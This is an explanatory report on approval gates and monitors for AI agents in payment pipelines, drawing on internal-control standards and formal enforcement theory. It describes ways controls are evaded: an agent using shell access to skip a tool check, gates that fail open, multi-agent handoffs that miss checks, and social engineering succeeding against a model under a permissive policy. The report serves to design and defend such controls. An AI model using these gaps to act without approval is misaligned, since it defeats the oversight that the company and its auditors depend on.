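# Approval gates and monitors in automated decision pipelines

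## What separates a gate from a monitor

An approval gate is a checkpoint that an action in an automated system must pass before it takes effect, and that can block the action. A monitor records the action or raises an alert, but cannot stop it. Auditors classify controls by timing. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which set the rules for internal control in federal agencies, distinguish "preventive" controls, which work before an unintended event, from "detective" controls, which discover the event afterwards so that someone can correct it. Computer security has a similar pair in intrusion prevention systems and intrusion detection systems. Developers of AI agents, programs in which a language model sends payments or edits databases by itself, now build both kinds of check and often call either one a "guardrail".

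### An invoice, from proposal to settlement

Suppose a manufacturer pays its suppliers through an automated pipeline. A packaging firm emails an invoice for $18,400. An AI agent reads the PDF, finds the firm in the list of suppliers, assigns the cost to an account and proposes the payment amount, bank account and date. Products that do much of this work already exist. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent in the company's Business Central accounting software that watches a mailbox, extracts the invoice data, matches the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice. A person has to approve the draft before it becomes an invoice in the accounts, and also has to approve any new supplier.

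The manufacturer's pipeline also makes payments. A yes-or-no decision follows the proposal. If the decision is yes, the pipeline sends a payment order to the manufacturer's bank, the bank accepts it, and the payment settles when the money reaches the supplier.

This line has a commit point, after which an action has effects outside the pipeline and nobody can simply drop it. The law locates that point fairly precisely for bank payments. *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (New York State Senate, 2025), a provision of New York's commercial code, lets the manufacturer cancel its order if the notice reaches the bank in time for the bank to act on it before accepting the order. After acceptance, the manufacturer can cancel only if the bank agrees or a payment-system rule makes the bank's agreement unnecessary. Once the supplier's bank has accepted, the order must also have been unauthorised,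 or the sender must have paid twice, paid someone with no claim to the money, or paid too much. Even then, the supplier's bank can recover the money only as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows, and the manufacturer normally owes its bank the costs of the attempt.

Two errors at Citigroup fell on either side of this point. As Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, recounts from a Financial Times report, the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024. Two employees let the entry through. A third caught it 90 minutes after it posted, and the reversal took several hours, but no money had left the bank and correcting its own ledger was enough. In 2020 the same bank had wired $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon when it meant to send $7.8 million in interest. That money had gone, and Lake counts a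 two-year legal battle and a $400 million fine among the consequences. The smaller error did far more damage. (Citigroup maintains that its preventive controls would have kept the trillions from leaving, a claim that the episode never put to the test.)

A company can move its commit point to some extent. An agent that only writes drafts cannot reach it. If a pipeline collects the day's payments and sends them at five o'clock, every check has until then to work.

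### Four powers over a payment

A component that sees the proposed payment may have any of four powers over it.

| Power | What happens to the payment | Where on the timeline it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Record | It goes ahead, and someone can examine it later | At any stage |
| Warn | It goes ahead unless a person steps in by other means | Before the commit point, to save the money; later, to start recovering it |
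| Hold for an answer | It waits | Before the commit point only |
| Refuse | It never becomes a payment order | Before the commit point only |

A gate can hold or refuse an action, and nearly always keeps records as well, whereas a monitor can only record and warn. Some checks can also replace an action with a harmless one, but this power matters mostly in the formal theory of enforcement. The approver decides whether the gate lets an action through, and may be a fixed rule, a person in the finance department, or another AI model. A fixed rule might, for example, refuse any payment to a bank account that the supplier registered less than 30 days ago. GAO accepts approval without human intervention, which it regards as a way to speed up lower-risk transactions, provided that people review whatever the rules flag.

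An alarm calls on a person to act and does nothing by itself. Its weakness is the time the person needs. In the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Scarfone and Mell (2007) note that an alert typically carries only basic information, so the administrator must go back to the system for the rest. In the invoice pipeline, the payment keeps moving while somebody investigates the alarm.

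A payment can get past a gate through an override or a bypass. An override is a decision to let one refused payment proceed. For example, the gate stops the $18,400 payment because the supplier's account number has changed, and the finance director phones the supplier, confirms the new number and releases the payment. A bypass is a state or route in which payments do not reach the gate, such as when somebody switches the check off during the year-end rush or pays directly on the bank's website. An override can leave a record of the refusal, who released the payment and why, but a bypass may leave no record. GAO uses "management override" to mean managers circumventing existing controls, which includes much of what this report calls bypass.

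### Three tests

Whether a component is a gate depends on its behaviour, not on what the vendor calls it or the rule inside it. Three questions show how it behaves.

A gate makes an action wait for a check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes an approval mechanism for agents that holds back sensitive tool calls, which are requests to run an outside function such as a bank transfer. Instead of running the call, the software records an interruption and returns a saved state to the application. The run resumes only after someone approves or rejects the call, even if that happens the next day. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, which documents checks in one version of the same toolkit, describes a check on user input that by default starts alongside the agent to save time. The agent may already have run tools by the time this check triggers. A setting makes the agent wait for the check, which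 turns it into a gate even though the rule and the model applying it stay the same.

The same is true in older fields. GAO lists data matching, which compares a claim with other databases, as both a preventive and a detective control, and says many controls can be either, depending on when and how an agency uses them. Scarfone and Mell distinguish intrusion prevention from intrusion detection by one characteristic, the ability to try to stop the threat. Administrators can usually turn that ability off, which makes a prevention system work as a detection system.

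A gate need not delay an action for long. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents a specification that intercepts each tool call and checks it against a written policy before the call runs, with a median delay of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 measurements. Making the action wait is not enough, though, because the gate may approve every request. In a live contest with a $5,000 bounty, social engineering worked on the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable population of attackers failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. A policy that refused everything would also stop every attack, so evaluating the restrictive policy requires knowing how many legitimate payments it would refuse.

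A gate may get no answer because the approver is on holiday or the program that runs the check has crashed. If the payment is then held, the gate fails closed. If it goes out, the gate fails open and has at most the powers of a monitor until the fault is fixed. A guardrails library from OpenAI fails open by default. When a check cannot run, for instance because a developer mistyped the model's name, the software reports that nothing triggered. The developer has to turn on a strict mode to get an error instead. For cybersecurity work, however, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if a review times out. Choosing the default for each action is a design decision that should be made before a check first fails.

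**Can the proposer act without asking?** If the agent holds the password to the company's bank account, it can skip the approval step. Such gaps can be hard to see. The tool checks in OpenAI's *Guardrails* cover functions the developer has defined, but not the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands or applying patches to files. An agent with a shell and the bank credentials could send the $18,400 from the command line without triggering the check on the "pay supplier" function.

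One remedy is to make the tool itself require proof of approval. In *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper from a company that builds such a system, the gate issues a signed token tied to the exact action, and the tool will not run without one. In tests on a single workstation, none of 10,000 direct calls that skipped the gate succeeded. The paper also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by its own definition would mean that about seven in every 10,000 attempts executed without a valid token. Fatmi attributes this gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests. The design fits the paper's description of the system as "non-bypassable", but the measurements do not yet fully support it.

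### The monitor that stops the next payment

Many components are harder to classify because they act too late to stop the payment that triggers them but in time to stop later ones, so they are monitors for the first payment and gates for those that follow. Suppose a fraudster has altered the account number on the packaging firm's invoice. The pipeline pays at ten o'clock and the bank accepts the order. At twenty past ten, a fraud detector that reads completed payments finds that the account belongs to somebody else and puts a block on the supplier. At eleven, the agent proposes a second payment to the same account, and the pipeline refuses it because it checks for blocks before sending anything.

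Strictly speaking, the gate at eleven o'clock is the lookup, so the three tests apply to it. The detector is the gate's approver. If the detector crashes, no new blocks appear and every payment looks clean, so this arrangement fails open unless someone designs it otherwise.

OpenAI's parallel check also works this way. It halts the run when it triggers, but it doesn't undo what the tools have already done. The same is true of some measures that Scarfone and Mell class as prevention. Ending an attacker's session or reconfiguring a firewall to block the attacker affects only traffic that comes after the detection.

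The value of a delayed halt depends on how the harm is spread across the actions. If fraudulent payments of amount a leave at a rate of r per hour, and the detector takes d hours to stop them, roughly r × d × a is lost before the halt. With 30 payments an hour of $2,000 each and a delay of twenty minutes, the loss is $20,000. If the fraudster had 500 such invoices lined up, worth $1 million in total, the halt prevents 98% of the theft. But if the $1 million was on a single invoice, a halt after the commit point prevents none of it, however quickly it comes. The losses that build up during a delay are why GAO says the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how promptly the correction comes, and why it tells managers who cannot install the preventive control they would prefer to strengthen and speed up the detective ones.

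### What records are for

GAO instructs managers to consider preventive controls first because these generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources. In recent writing on AI agents, Fatmi says more bluntly that logging cannot replace authorisation before the action. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) similarly criticises tools that log agents' runs, because people inspect the data afterwards and the run itself doesn't change. Both are right about a pending payment, but refusing it settles only whether that payment goes out, and a company also needs information that a refusal doesn't provide.

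The manufacturer may need to reconstruct what happened. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a log record the task a human approved, the chain of authority under which the agent acted, each tool's inputs and outputs, and the result of the policy check, including the rule that matched. From such a log, the manufacturer can establish months later that the agent took the account number from a forged second page and that the check compared only the supplier's name. Fatmi adds the policy version and a fingerprint of the system's state, so that an auditor can rerun the decision and see whether a stricter policy would have changed it. Someone has to keep these records long enough. Microsoft stores its agent's prompts and responses for 20 days, for support requests, but a dispute with a supplier can easily surface later.

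Records also let a company assign responsibility. Microsoft gives its agent its own user identity, so that nobody can confuse the agent's entries with a clerk's. The idea is old in computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call an entity that a system grants authorisations to a "principal", and describe it as the unit of accountability. They allow for several people to use the same principal. If three clerks share one login, the records can't show which of them made an entry.

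A fixed rule also misses harms that its author did not foresee. A new type of fraud passes the gate and shows up, if at all, as an odd pattern in payments already made, which is why GAO recommends searching transactions for outliers. The amounts that get past existing checks can be very large. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reports that 15 US federal agencies estimated their improper payments for fiscal year 2025 at about $186 billion, most of it overpayments. A gate cannot count the improper payments it missed, because it approved them all as proper.

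For the same reason, a company needs records to check the gate itself. Scarfone and Mell describe giving an intrusion detection system a copy of the firewall's rules so that it raises an alert when it sees traffic the firewall should have blocked. The manufacturer can do the same by comparing its bank statement with the gate's list of approvals. Any payment on the statement without an approval bypassed the gate. Such a payment leaves no entry in the gate's own log, so the evidence has to come from records made after the commit point.

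All these uses assume that the agent cannot edit the record. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over the agent could erase the traces, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends append-only storage in which each entry is cryptographically chained to the one before. The equivalent in offices is separation of duties. GAO tells managers to consider having different people authorize transactions, keep custody of assets and do the accounting, but acknowledges that two employees can still defeat this arrangement by colluding.

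### Authority to refuse

A clerk in the manufacturer's finance department can approve or reject any payment by pressing a button on a screen. Suppose that 400 payments arrive each afternoon, the screen shows only a name and an amount, and the last clerk who delayed a big supplier's payment was reprimanded for it. The clerk will approve nearly everything, even though the pipeline passes all three tests.

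The clerk lacks a refusal right, meaning the recognised authority to say no and the time, information and protection needed to use it. Laws and professional rules grant this authority in various forms, but a company can also grant or withhold it through the way it organises the work. On information, OpenAI advises developers to show a reviewer the exact proposed action and the context needed to evaluate it. After the $81 trillion entry, Anna Kooi of the advisory firm Wipfli told Lake that two employees missing the error pointed to possible gaps in training, alert thresholds or "cultural complacency". Improving the "reject" button would not fix any of these problems.

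Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access to an object. They saw its purpose as creating an opportunity for human judgment. A person who cannot in practice refuse adds delay but no judgment.

Fixed rules and AI models need no protection from reprimand, but their refusals mean little if any sales manager can have one lifted with a phone call. Their right to refuse therefore depends on who may change the rule and who may override it. Conversely, the manufacturer's internal auditor may have full authority to forbid a payment but learn of it only from a month-end report, too late to stop it.

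## Which rules can be enforced in advance and which can only be detected

Even a gate that sees every payment, never crashes and has full authority to refuse cannot enforce every rule a company might write. It can enforce "never pay an account that the supplier registered less than 30 days ago" by refusing any payment that would break the rule. It cannot enforce "pay every approved invoice within 30 days", because that rule is broken when a payment isn't made, and the gate can only refuse payments. Since 2000, computer scientists have proved which rules such a gate can and cannot enforce. Better engineering cannot remove these limits, although changing what the gate controls sometimes can.

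### Safety properties

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. These include firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems and hardware. The literature calls them monitors, but in this report's terms they are gates.

Schneider treats a run of the program as a sequence of steps and derives three conditions that a policy must meet before such a mechanism can enforce it:

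- The policy must judge each run by itself, since the mechanism sees only the run in front of it and not the runs that might have happened instead.
- Once an unfinished run violates the policy, no later step may make it acceptable again. The program could stop at any moment, so the mechanism cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
- Every forbidden run must violate the policy after a finite number of steps. Otherwise there is no moment at which to intervene.

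A policy that meets all three is a "safety property", a rule that something bad never happens. Formally, if P is the set of acceptable runs, then every run σ outside P has a finite beginning σ′ that no run in P shares. Schneider proved that a mechanism of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

Rules that something good must eventually happen (liveness properties) fail this test. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A mechanism can stop the provider from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot make the provider deliver, because the provider may stop. A monitor cannot detect a violation of such a rule either, unless the rule has a deadline. If an invoice must be paid "eventually", the company might still pay it on any given day, so nobody can identify when the breach occurred.

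For safety properties, Schneider describes the gate as a "security automaton", a set of states and rules for moving between them. The gate runs the automaton alongside the program and feeds it each step the program is about to take. The step goes ahead if the automaton has a move for it; otherwise, the gate terminates the program. His simplest example, which forbids sending any message after reading a file, needs only two states. For an agent that handles invoices, it might work as follows.

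| Proposed action | State before | Result | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send: acknowledge the invoice | No file read | Goes ahead | No file read |
| FileRead: open a contract | No file read | Goes ahead | File read |
| Post an entry in the accounts | File read | Goes ahead | File read |
| Send: email the supplier | File read | No move exists, so the gate stops the program | – |

The gate allows the first message and stops the second, even if they are identical, because the automaton stores one fact about the past. Other rules need more memory. A daily limit on payments to each supplier, for example, needs a running total per supplier.

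Gates for AI agents usually do something milder than terminate the whole program. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate that works out the state a tool call would produce. If the policy forbids that state, the gate discards the call and sends the agent feedback so that the agent can try something else. Schneider considered this variation and concluded that allowing it does not widen the class of enforceable policies.

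A company can often turn an unenforceable duty into an enforceable rule by attaching it to an action that a gate can refuse. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces the rules in AI agents' skill specifications, expresses those rules as safety properties. One of its patterns requires an obligation to be met before the agent releases a document. Similarly, a gate can't make an agent file a tax form, but it can refuse a payment until the agent has filed the form.

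### Why information flow falls outside

Information-flow policies restrict what an outsider can infer from a system's behaviour. They fail the condition that each run can be judged by itself. Suppose the agent has read a rival supplier's confidential bid and then emails the packaging firm: "Your price is too high." Whether the email leaks the bid depends on what the agent would have written if the bid had been different. If it would have sent the same email whatever the bid, the packaging firm learns nothing about the rival. If a higher bid would have produced "Your price is fine", the firm learns something. The actual run contains one bid and one email, and looks the same in both cases. Inspecting that run therefore cannot show whether the email leaked the bid, either at a gate beforehand or in an audit a year later.

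Ruling out some runs can never break a safety property, but Schneider points out that it can break an information-flow policy. If every combination of secret and message can occur, the message reveals nothing about the secret. Removing some combinations may create a correlation between the two. Since a gate works by removing runs, it could create a leak itself. For example, if it blocked emails only when the rival's bid was low, the supplier could learn something about the bid from not receiving an email.

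In practice, designers enforce a stricter rule that implies the one they want. "No Send after FileRead" is such a rule, but it also blocks harmless emails. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker call this "conservative" enforcement in *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002). They note that a gate can enforce any policy conservatively by halting on every input, if doing nothing complies with the policy.

### Actions a gate can stop and actions it can only see

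A rule must be a safety property to be enforceable, but not every safety property can be enforced. Schneider's own counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because the violation is visible and final once the time is up. But a mechanism that works by halting the program can't enforce the rule, because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the mechanism can enforce it, because halting the program also stops the count.

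*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds this distinction into the theory by dividing actions into controllable ones, which the gate can prevent, and only-observable ones, which it can observe but not prevent. A clock tick is only observable, and for many gates an administrator's decision to give somebody new permissions is too. If a controllable action would violate the policy, the gate stops the system, but it can only detect a violation caused by an only-observable action.

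They define enforceability formally as follows. Let Σ be the set of all actions, O the set of only-observable actions, U the set of runs that can occur, and P the policy, which is again a set of acceptable runs. P is enforceable if there is a computer program M (formally a Turing machine) that can make the gate's decisions. Let A be the set of finite runs that M accepts, and trunc(A) the set of runs in A whose beginnings are all in A too. These are the runs that the gate would have allowed at every step. M must meet four conditions.

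| Condition in symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M halts on (trunc(A) · Σ) ∩ U | Whatever action comes next, the gate gets an answer |
| M accepts (trunc(A) · O) ∩ U | An action that the gate cannot stop never turns a compliant run into a violation |
| cl(trunc(A)) ∩ U = P ∩ U | The gate lets through exactly the acceptable runs |
| ε ∈ A | Doing nothing is compliant |

The dot means "followed by one more action", ε is the empty run, and cl adds every infinite run whose finite beginnings are all in the set.

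The equation in the third row combines two requirements. Soundness means every run the gate lets through is acceptable (the left side is contained in the right). Transparency means the gate lets every acceptable run through (the right side is contained in the left). Refusing all payments satisfies only soundness, and approving everything satisfies only transparency.

Basin and colleagues apply the definition to two policies that look alike. Both set a limit of three time units, and the gate tracks time through a "tick" action that occurs after each unit.

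The first policy forbids any login for at least three time units after a failure. The gate can observe failures and ticks, but it can block only logins. After a failure, it counts ticks and blocks every login until more than three have passed. Three ticks would not be enough, because the failure may have happened just before the first one. The policy is enforceable because a run such as "fail, tick, tick, login" violates it only at the login, which the gate can block.

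The second policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request, unless the system stops in the meantime. The run "request, tick, tick, tick" is still compliant, because the delivery could come now, so M must accept it. The next action may be another tick, which M must also accept because the gate cannot stop a tick. But "request, tick, tick, tick, tick" violates the policy, and accepting it contradicts the third condition. No program M can meet all four conditions, so the policy is not enforceable. The gate could avoid late deliveries by refusing every request, but it would also block requests that the system would have fulfilled on time, and transparency rules that out.

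The two policies differ in the action that completes the violation, which is a login in one case and a tick in the other. Schneider's theorem doesn't distinguish them, because both are safety properties in the ordinary sense. Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable if and only if it meets three conditions. Every violating run must become irreparable at an action that the gate controls. A program must be able to decide which unfinished runs can still turn out acceptable. And the empty run must be acceptable.

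### What a hold queue adds

The gates described so far can only allow an action or stop it. In 2002, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker introduced edit automata, which can also suppress an action while the program continues, and insert actions that the program did not take. Their *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. With these two powers, an edit automaton can also do what the earlier gates did. It accepts an action by inserting a copy and suppressing the original, and halts the program by suppressing everything from then on.

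A hold queue is an edit automaton. Suppose the manufacturer requires every payment to be followed by a matching entry in the accounts, and the agent proposes the payment first. A gate that can only allow or refuse the payment risks either sending it without a matching entry ever following or blocking an agent that was about to comply. A hold queue suppresses the payment and lets the agent continue as if the payment had gone out. It inserts both actions, in their original order, only if the agent proposes the entry.

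Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves the corresponding limit for gates on AI agents' tool calls. A gate that must decide on each irreversible call before it runs, and cannot store the call for later, can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce Ray's example, "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm", which is almost the same as the manufacturer's rule. Letting the gate replace a call with a harmless one does not change this.

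The extra power comes from delaying actions. Bauer and colleagues found in 2002 that if a gate must pass compliant actions through one by one as they arrive, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, even edit automata can enforce only safety properties. The 2005 paper drops the requirement to pass actions through as they arrive and finds that edit automata can then enforce a larger class of properties. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) finds the earlier limit again for chains of filters that can rewrite a stream of symbols. If the filters must reproduce every acceptable stream as it arrives, they can enforce a rule only if no violation can be repaired by later symbols.

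Ligatti and colleagues call the larger class "renewal" properties. Roughly, an endless run must be acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state, which gives the queue repeated chances to release what it holds. Rules about transactions generally have this form, but some useful rules do not. If the agent always proposes the next payment before posting the entry for the previous one, at least one payment always lacks its entry, and a queue that preserves the order of all actions never releases anything. A company can avoid this by holding each payment separately, if it doesn't mind reordering actions for different suppliers.

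If every run ends, the restriction disappears, because every property is then a renewal property. This is a theoretical argument for collecting the day's payments and sending them together at five o'clock. Before sending them, the gate can check any rule about the whole batch that a program can decide, including rules that a gate that approves payments one at a time could never enforce.

A monitor that can insert actions can also enforce some deadlines that a monitor limited to refusing actions cannot. Bauer and colleagues describe an automaton that releases a resource on the program's behalf when the time limit arrives. Similarly, a pipeline can keep the 30-day rule if it has the authority and the funds to pay approved invoices by itself on day 29.

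To hold an action, the queue has to act as though the action had happened, which is impossible when the program needs a result that only the outside world can provide. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. A gate cannot pretend to send the email, wait for the reply, check what the program does with the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. The manufacturer's queue could get stuck in the same way. If the entry in the accounts must contain the bank's reference number, the agent cannot write the entry until the bank has the payment, and the queue won't release the payment until the agent has written the entry.

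Delaying an action can also change its effect. A payment in euros held overnight may go out at a different exchange rate. And a gate cannot insert an action it has no means to perform, such as issuing a document that needs someone else's cryptographic signature.

Basin and colleagues object more generally that it remains unclear how an edit automaton would interact with a real system. They point to a later model by Ligatti and Reddy, in which the gate receives requests, can consult the outside system, and returns a result to the program.

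Most approval queues for AI agents, including OpenAI's approval mechanism, pause the agent instead of giving it a false result to act on. A paused agent cannot take its next step, so the queue can wait for a person's answer but not for the agent to write a ledger entry. Such a queue can enforce "no payment without approval", but this is a safety property, so a gate could also enforce it by refusing unapproved payments. The main benefit of pausing is that the agent does not have to propose the payment again.

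### A gate for some rules and a monitor for others

Whether a component is a gate therefore depends on which actions it controls, so it can be a gate for one rule and not for another. The same check, in the same position in the manufacturer's pipeline, is a gate for the rules in the first two rows below and at most a monitor for the others.

| Rule | What completes a violation | What the check can do |
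|---|---|---|
| No payment to an account registered less than 30 days ago | A payment order, which it controls | Refuse |
| No more than $50,000 a day to one supplier | A payment order, which it controls | Refuse, using a running total |
| Pay every approved invoice within 30 days | The passing of time | Warn beforehand and record the breach |
| Nobody pays directly on the bank's website | A person's action outside the pipeline | Detect it on the bank statement |
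| Settle every invoice eventually | Nothing, at any finite time | Nothing, until someone sets a deadline |
| Emails reveal nothing about rival bids | Nothing visible in a single run | Enforce a stricter rule instead |

The company could prevent the direct payments in the fourth row if it removed everyone's login to the bank's website and routed all payments through the pipeline.

Whether a single rule is enforceable can also depend on what the gate controls. Basin and colleagues consider a rule that requires a system, after any failure, to undo its previous steps in reverse order before it continues. The rule would be enforceable if the gate could prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure may occur during the undoing.

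Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, make the same distinction for AI agents. In their formal model, a safeguard can suppress only the events that the system controls, not the actions of users or the environment. In their example, an agent helps Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft and records that it is ready, and Oma then edits a required field. The safeguard cannot stop her from editing, but it can refuse to rely on the old check when the agent next tries to mark the application as ready.

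*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) offers companies a rough test for screening a long list of requirements. A rule is a strong candidate for runtime enforcement only if the event is observable before it happens, the rule is determinate enough to apply, the business can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. The paper acknowledges that these criteria are heuristics, and they combine the question of whether a gate can enforce a rule with the question of whether it should. For example, a gate can enforce a rule whose breach would be easy to correct afterwards, but the company may decide that enforcement isn't worth the delay.

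### What the theory assumes

A gate can enforce a rule in advance only if a program can work out in finite time, for every proposed action, whether the rule permits it. Limits, lists and required sequences usually meet this condition. "Refuse any script that would ever make a payment" does not, because no program can determine in general what another program will eventually do. The usual solution is to let the script run and put the gate on the payment call. Another is to require a proof with the agent's tool call, as in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026). Checking the proof is much easier for the gate than working out whether the call is safe. Schneider's theorem does not cover methods that analyse a program in advance, because they use information about all its possible runs, and he left open how much more they could enforce.

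Many rules that companies want to impose on AI agents are not determinate. Ray contrasts a daily limit on transfers, which a program can check exactly, with a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, which requires someone or something to judge whether a text contains personal data. For the second kind of rule, the theorem guarantees only that the gate acts correctly on the judgements it receives. How often those judgements are wrong is a separate problem.

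Decidability also matters when a company wants to check the rules themselves. Basin and colleagues show that if a policy is described by a finite-state machine, software can determine whether it is enforceable, although the worst cases may take impractically long. If the description also uses a stack as memory, no general procedure exists. Ray asks the more basic question of whether a set of rules can ever refuse anything. No program can answer this in general if the rules use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A program can answer it for a restricted language whose counters only go up, which still covers spending limits and bans on sending anything after a user has withdrawn permission. A company that wants to verify its rules before relying on them therefore has good reason to keep the rule language simple.

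The gate must observe every relevant action and identify it correctly. Schneider's automaton prevents messages after a file read only if its "Send" covers every way of sending a message, and he warns that some of these may be deep inside the system. The program must also be unable to tamper with the automaton's memory. The theory takes the rule as given, so the gate will not stop a harm that the rule does not describe, even one that an agent assembles from individually permitted steps.

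Observing every action may still not be enough, because the right decision can depend on facts outside the pipeline. Suppose the packaging firm's invoice shows a new account number. The firm may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have altered the invoice, and the gate receives the same document either way. Alglave and Cousot prove that a gate can accept exactly the right cases only if its observations distinguish every pair of possible worlds that call for opposite decisions. Where they don't, a sound gate has to refuse in both worlds, so an honest supplier has to wait too. A phone call to the supplier helps because it gives the gate an observation that differs between the two. Choosing the smallest sufficient set of such checks is computationally hard (NP-complete), even when all the possible worlds are already listed in a table.

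Detecting violations afterward also requires complete information. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes of checking a rule against the record: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or there is too little information to tell. One missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If the manufacturer's log omits who approved each payment, an auditor cannot use it to determine whether the agent followed the rule that a person must approve payments first.

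## Placing the gate so that no action goes round it

Schneider's automaton can enforce a rule only if it observes every relevant action and the program cannot tamper with the automaton. In a real pipeline, both conditions depend on where the gate is placed and who can access it. The standard account of these requirements in computer security dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers.

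### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of an Air Force panel that was worried about a malicious user with legitimate access to the machine and the ability to run any program on it. A barrier around the system doesn't help against someone inside it, so the defence has to control what each running program can access. An invoice agent is in much the same position as that user, because the company gave it access and anyone who can email it an invoice may be able to influence what it does.

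The panel proposed a "reference monitor", which in this report's terms is a gate, not a monitor. Every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user may do. The list can be a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions in the cells. The invoice agent's row might contain "read" under the supplier list, and "propose" but not "send" under the bank account.

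The hardware and software that do the checking must meet three requirements:

- They must be tamper-proof. If the agent can edit the rules, a refusal means nothing.
- They must always be invoked. Anderson allows the check to be suspended for some programs, but those programs then become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable. If the manufacturer's payroll software can pay people directly, it is part of the payment gate.
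- They must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know whether the check works correctly and always runs. Hiring people to break in is no substitute, because a failed break-in doesn't prove that there are no flaws.

Anderson used these requirements to explain why a Honeywell computer of the time, the HIS 635, could not be certified as secure. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read from or write to a device, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system could not itself meet the requirements for a checking mechanism, because with its supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams had also broken into it.

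An AI model that approves payments cannot meet the third requirement, because nobody can analyse its behaviour completely, but the software around it can. A small program can hold the bank credentials and send a payment only when it has a valid approval, whatever produced that approval. The model may still approve a bad payment, but the agent cannot make any payment without asking for approval.

### Every route and every stage

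Saltzer and Schroeder turned the second requirement into a design principle, "complete mediation", which requires the system to check every access to every object. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well, when designers are most likely to forget the check.

Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines, has a well-placed gate. Requests to create, change or delete something in the cluster go to a component called the API server, which can consult separate services called admission webhooks before carrying out a request. These services can refuse the request, but some actions can still bypass them.

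Kubernetes admission policies are objects in the cluster, so they do not exist until someone creates them, and a user with enough privileges can delete them (Kubernetes, 2026). *Manifest-Based Admission Control* calls the period at start-up without policies the "bootstrap gap". An experimental feature in version 1.36 loads policies from files before the API server accepts any requests.

A request may also bypass a gate by reaching the same object through a different version of the interface. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* gives the example of a webhook that checks changes made through one version. If it matches requests exactly, it never receives changes made through another. The default setting covers equivalent versions too. A webhook can also select requests by an object's labels, but users who write their own labels can then skip the check, so the project recommends this only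 for checks that users opt into.

Systems with several AI agents have similar gaps. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a manager agent hands an invoice to a payments agent, both checks may miss the payment. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect. For the manufacturer, the best place is the last component before the bank, because every route to a payment has to pass through it.

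Even with complete mediation, designers must decide what happens to an action that the rules don't mention. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "fail-safe defaults" is to refuse it, by listing what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. They argue that people are more likely to notice a mistaken refusal than a mistaken approval. If the manufacturer leaves an honest supplier off a list of approved accounts, the supplier soon complains. But if it leaves a fraudster off a list of forbidden accounts, the payment goes out, possibly unnoticed.

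### One payment, step by step

A gated payment goes through six steps.

| Step | What happens to the $18,400 payment | What breaks without the step |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | The gate receives the proposal before anything reaches the bank | The agent pays directly and no rule applies |
| Identify the requester | The gate authenticates the agent and establishes whose authority it is using | A program with a low limit can claim someone else's higher limit |
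| Fix the parameters | The gate stores the invoice number, payee, account number, amount, currency and date | The approver agrees to one payment and the pipeline sends another |
| Decide | The approver answers yes or no | Every payment goes through |
| Release | The pipeline sends exactly the stored payment, once | An approved payment may go out altered or twice |
| Record | The gate stores the proposal, the answer and the bank's response | Nobody can match the bank statement to the approvals |

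In Kubernetes, the API server sends the webhook a request that contains the results of the first three steps: a unique identifier, the authenticated user's name and groups, the operation, the proposed object and, for a change, the existing one. With both versions of an invoice, a rule can likewise respond to a changed account number. The user's identity comes from the API server's own authentication, so an agent can't establish who is making the request by writing "the finance director asked for this" in its proposal.

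The order of the steps also matters, because a step that runs after the gate can change what was approved. In Kubernetes, some webhooks modify a request, for instance by filling in missing values, and others only accept or reject it. Kubernetes runs the modifying webhooks first so that the others check the final version. If the manufacturer converted dollars into euros after the gate, the approver would have approved an amount that the bank never received.

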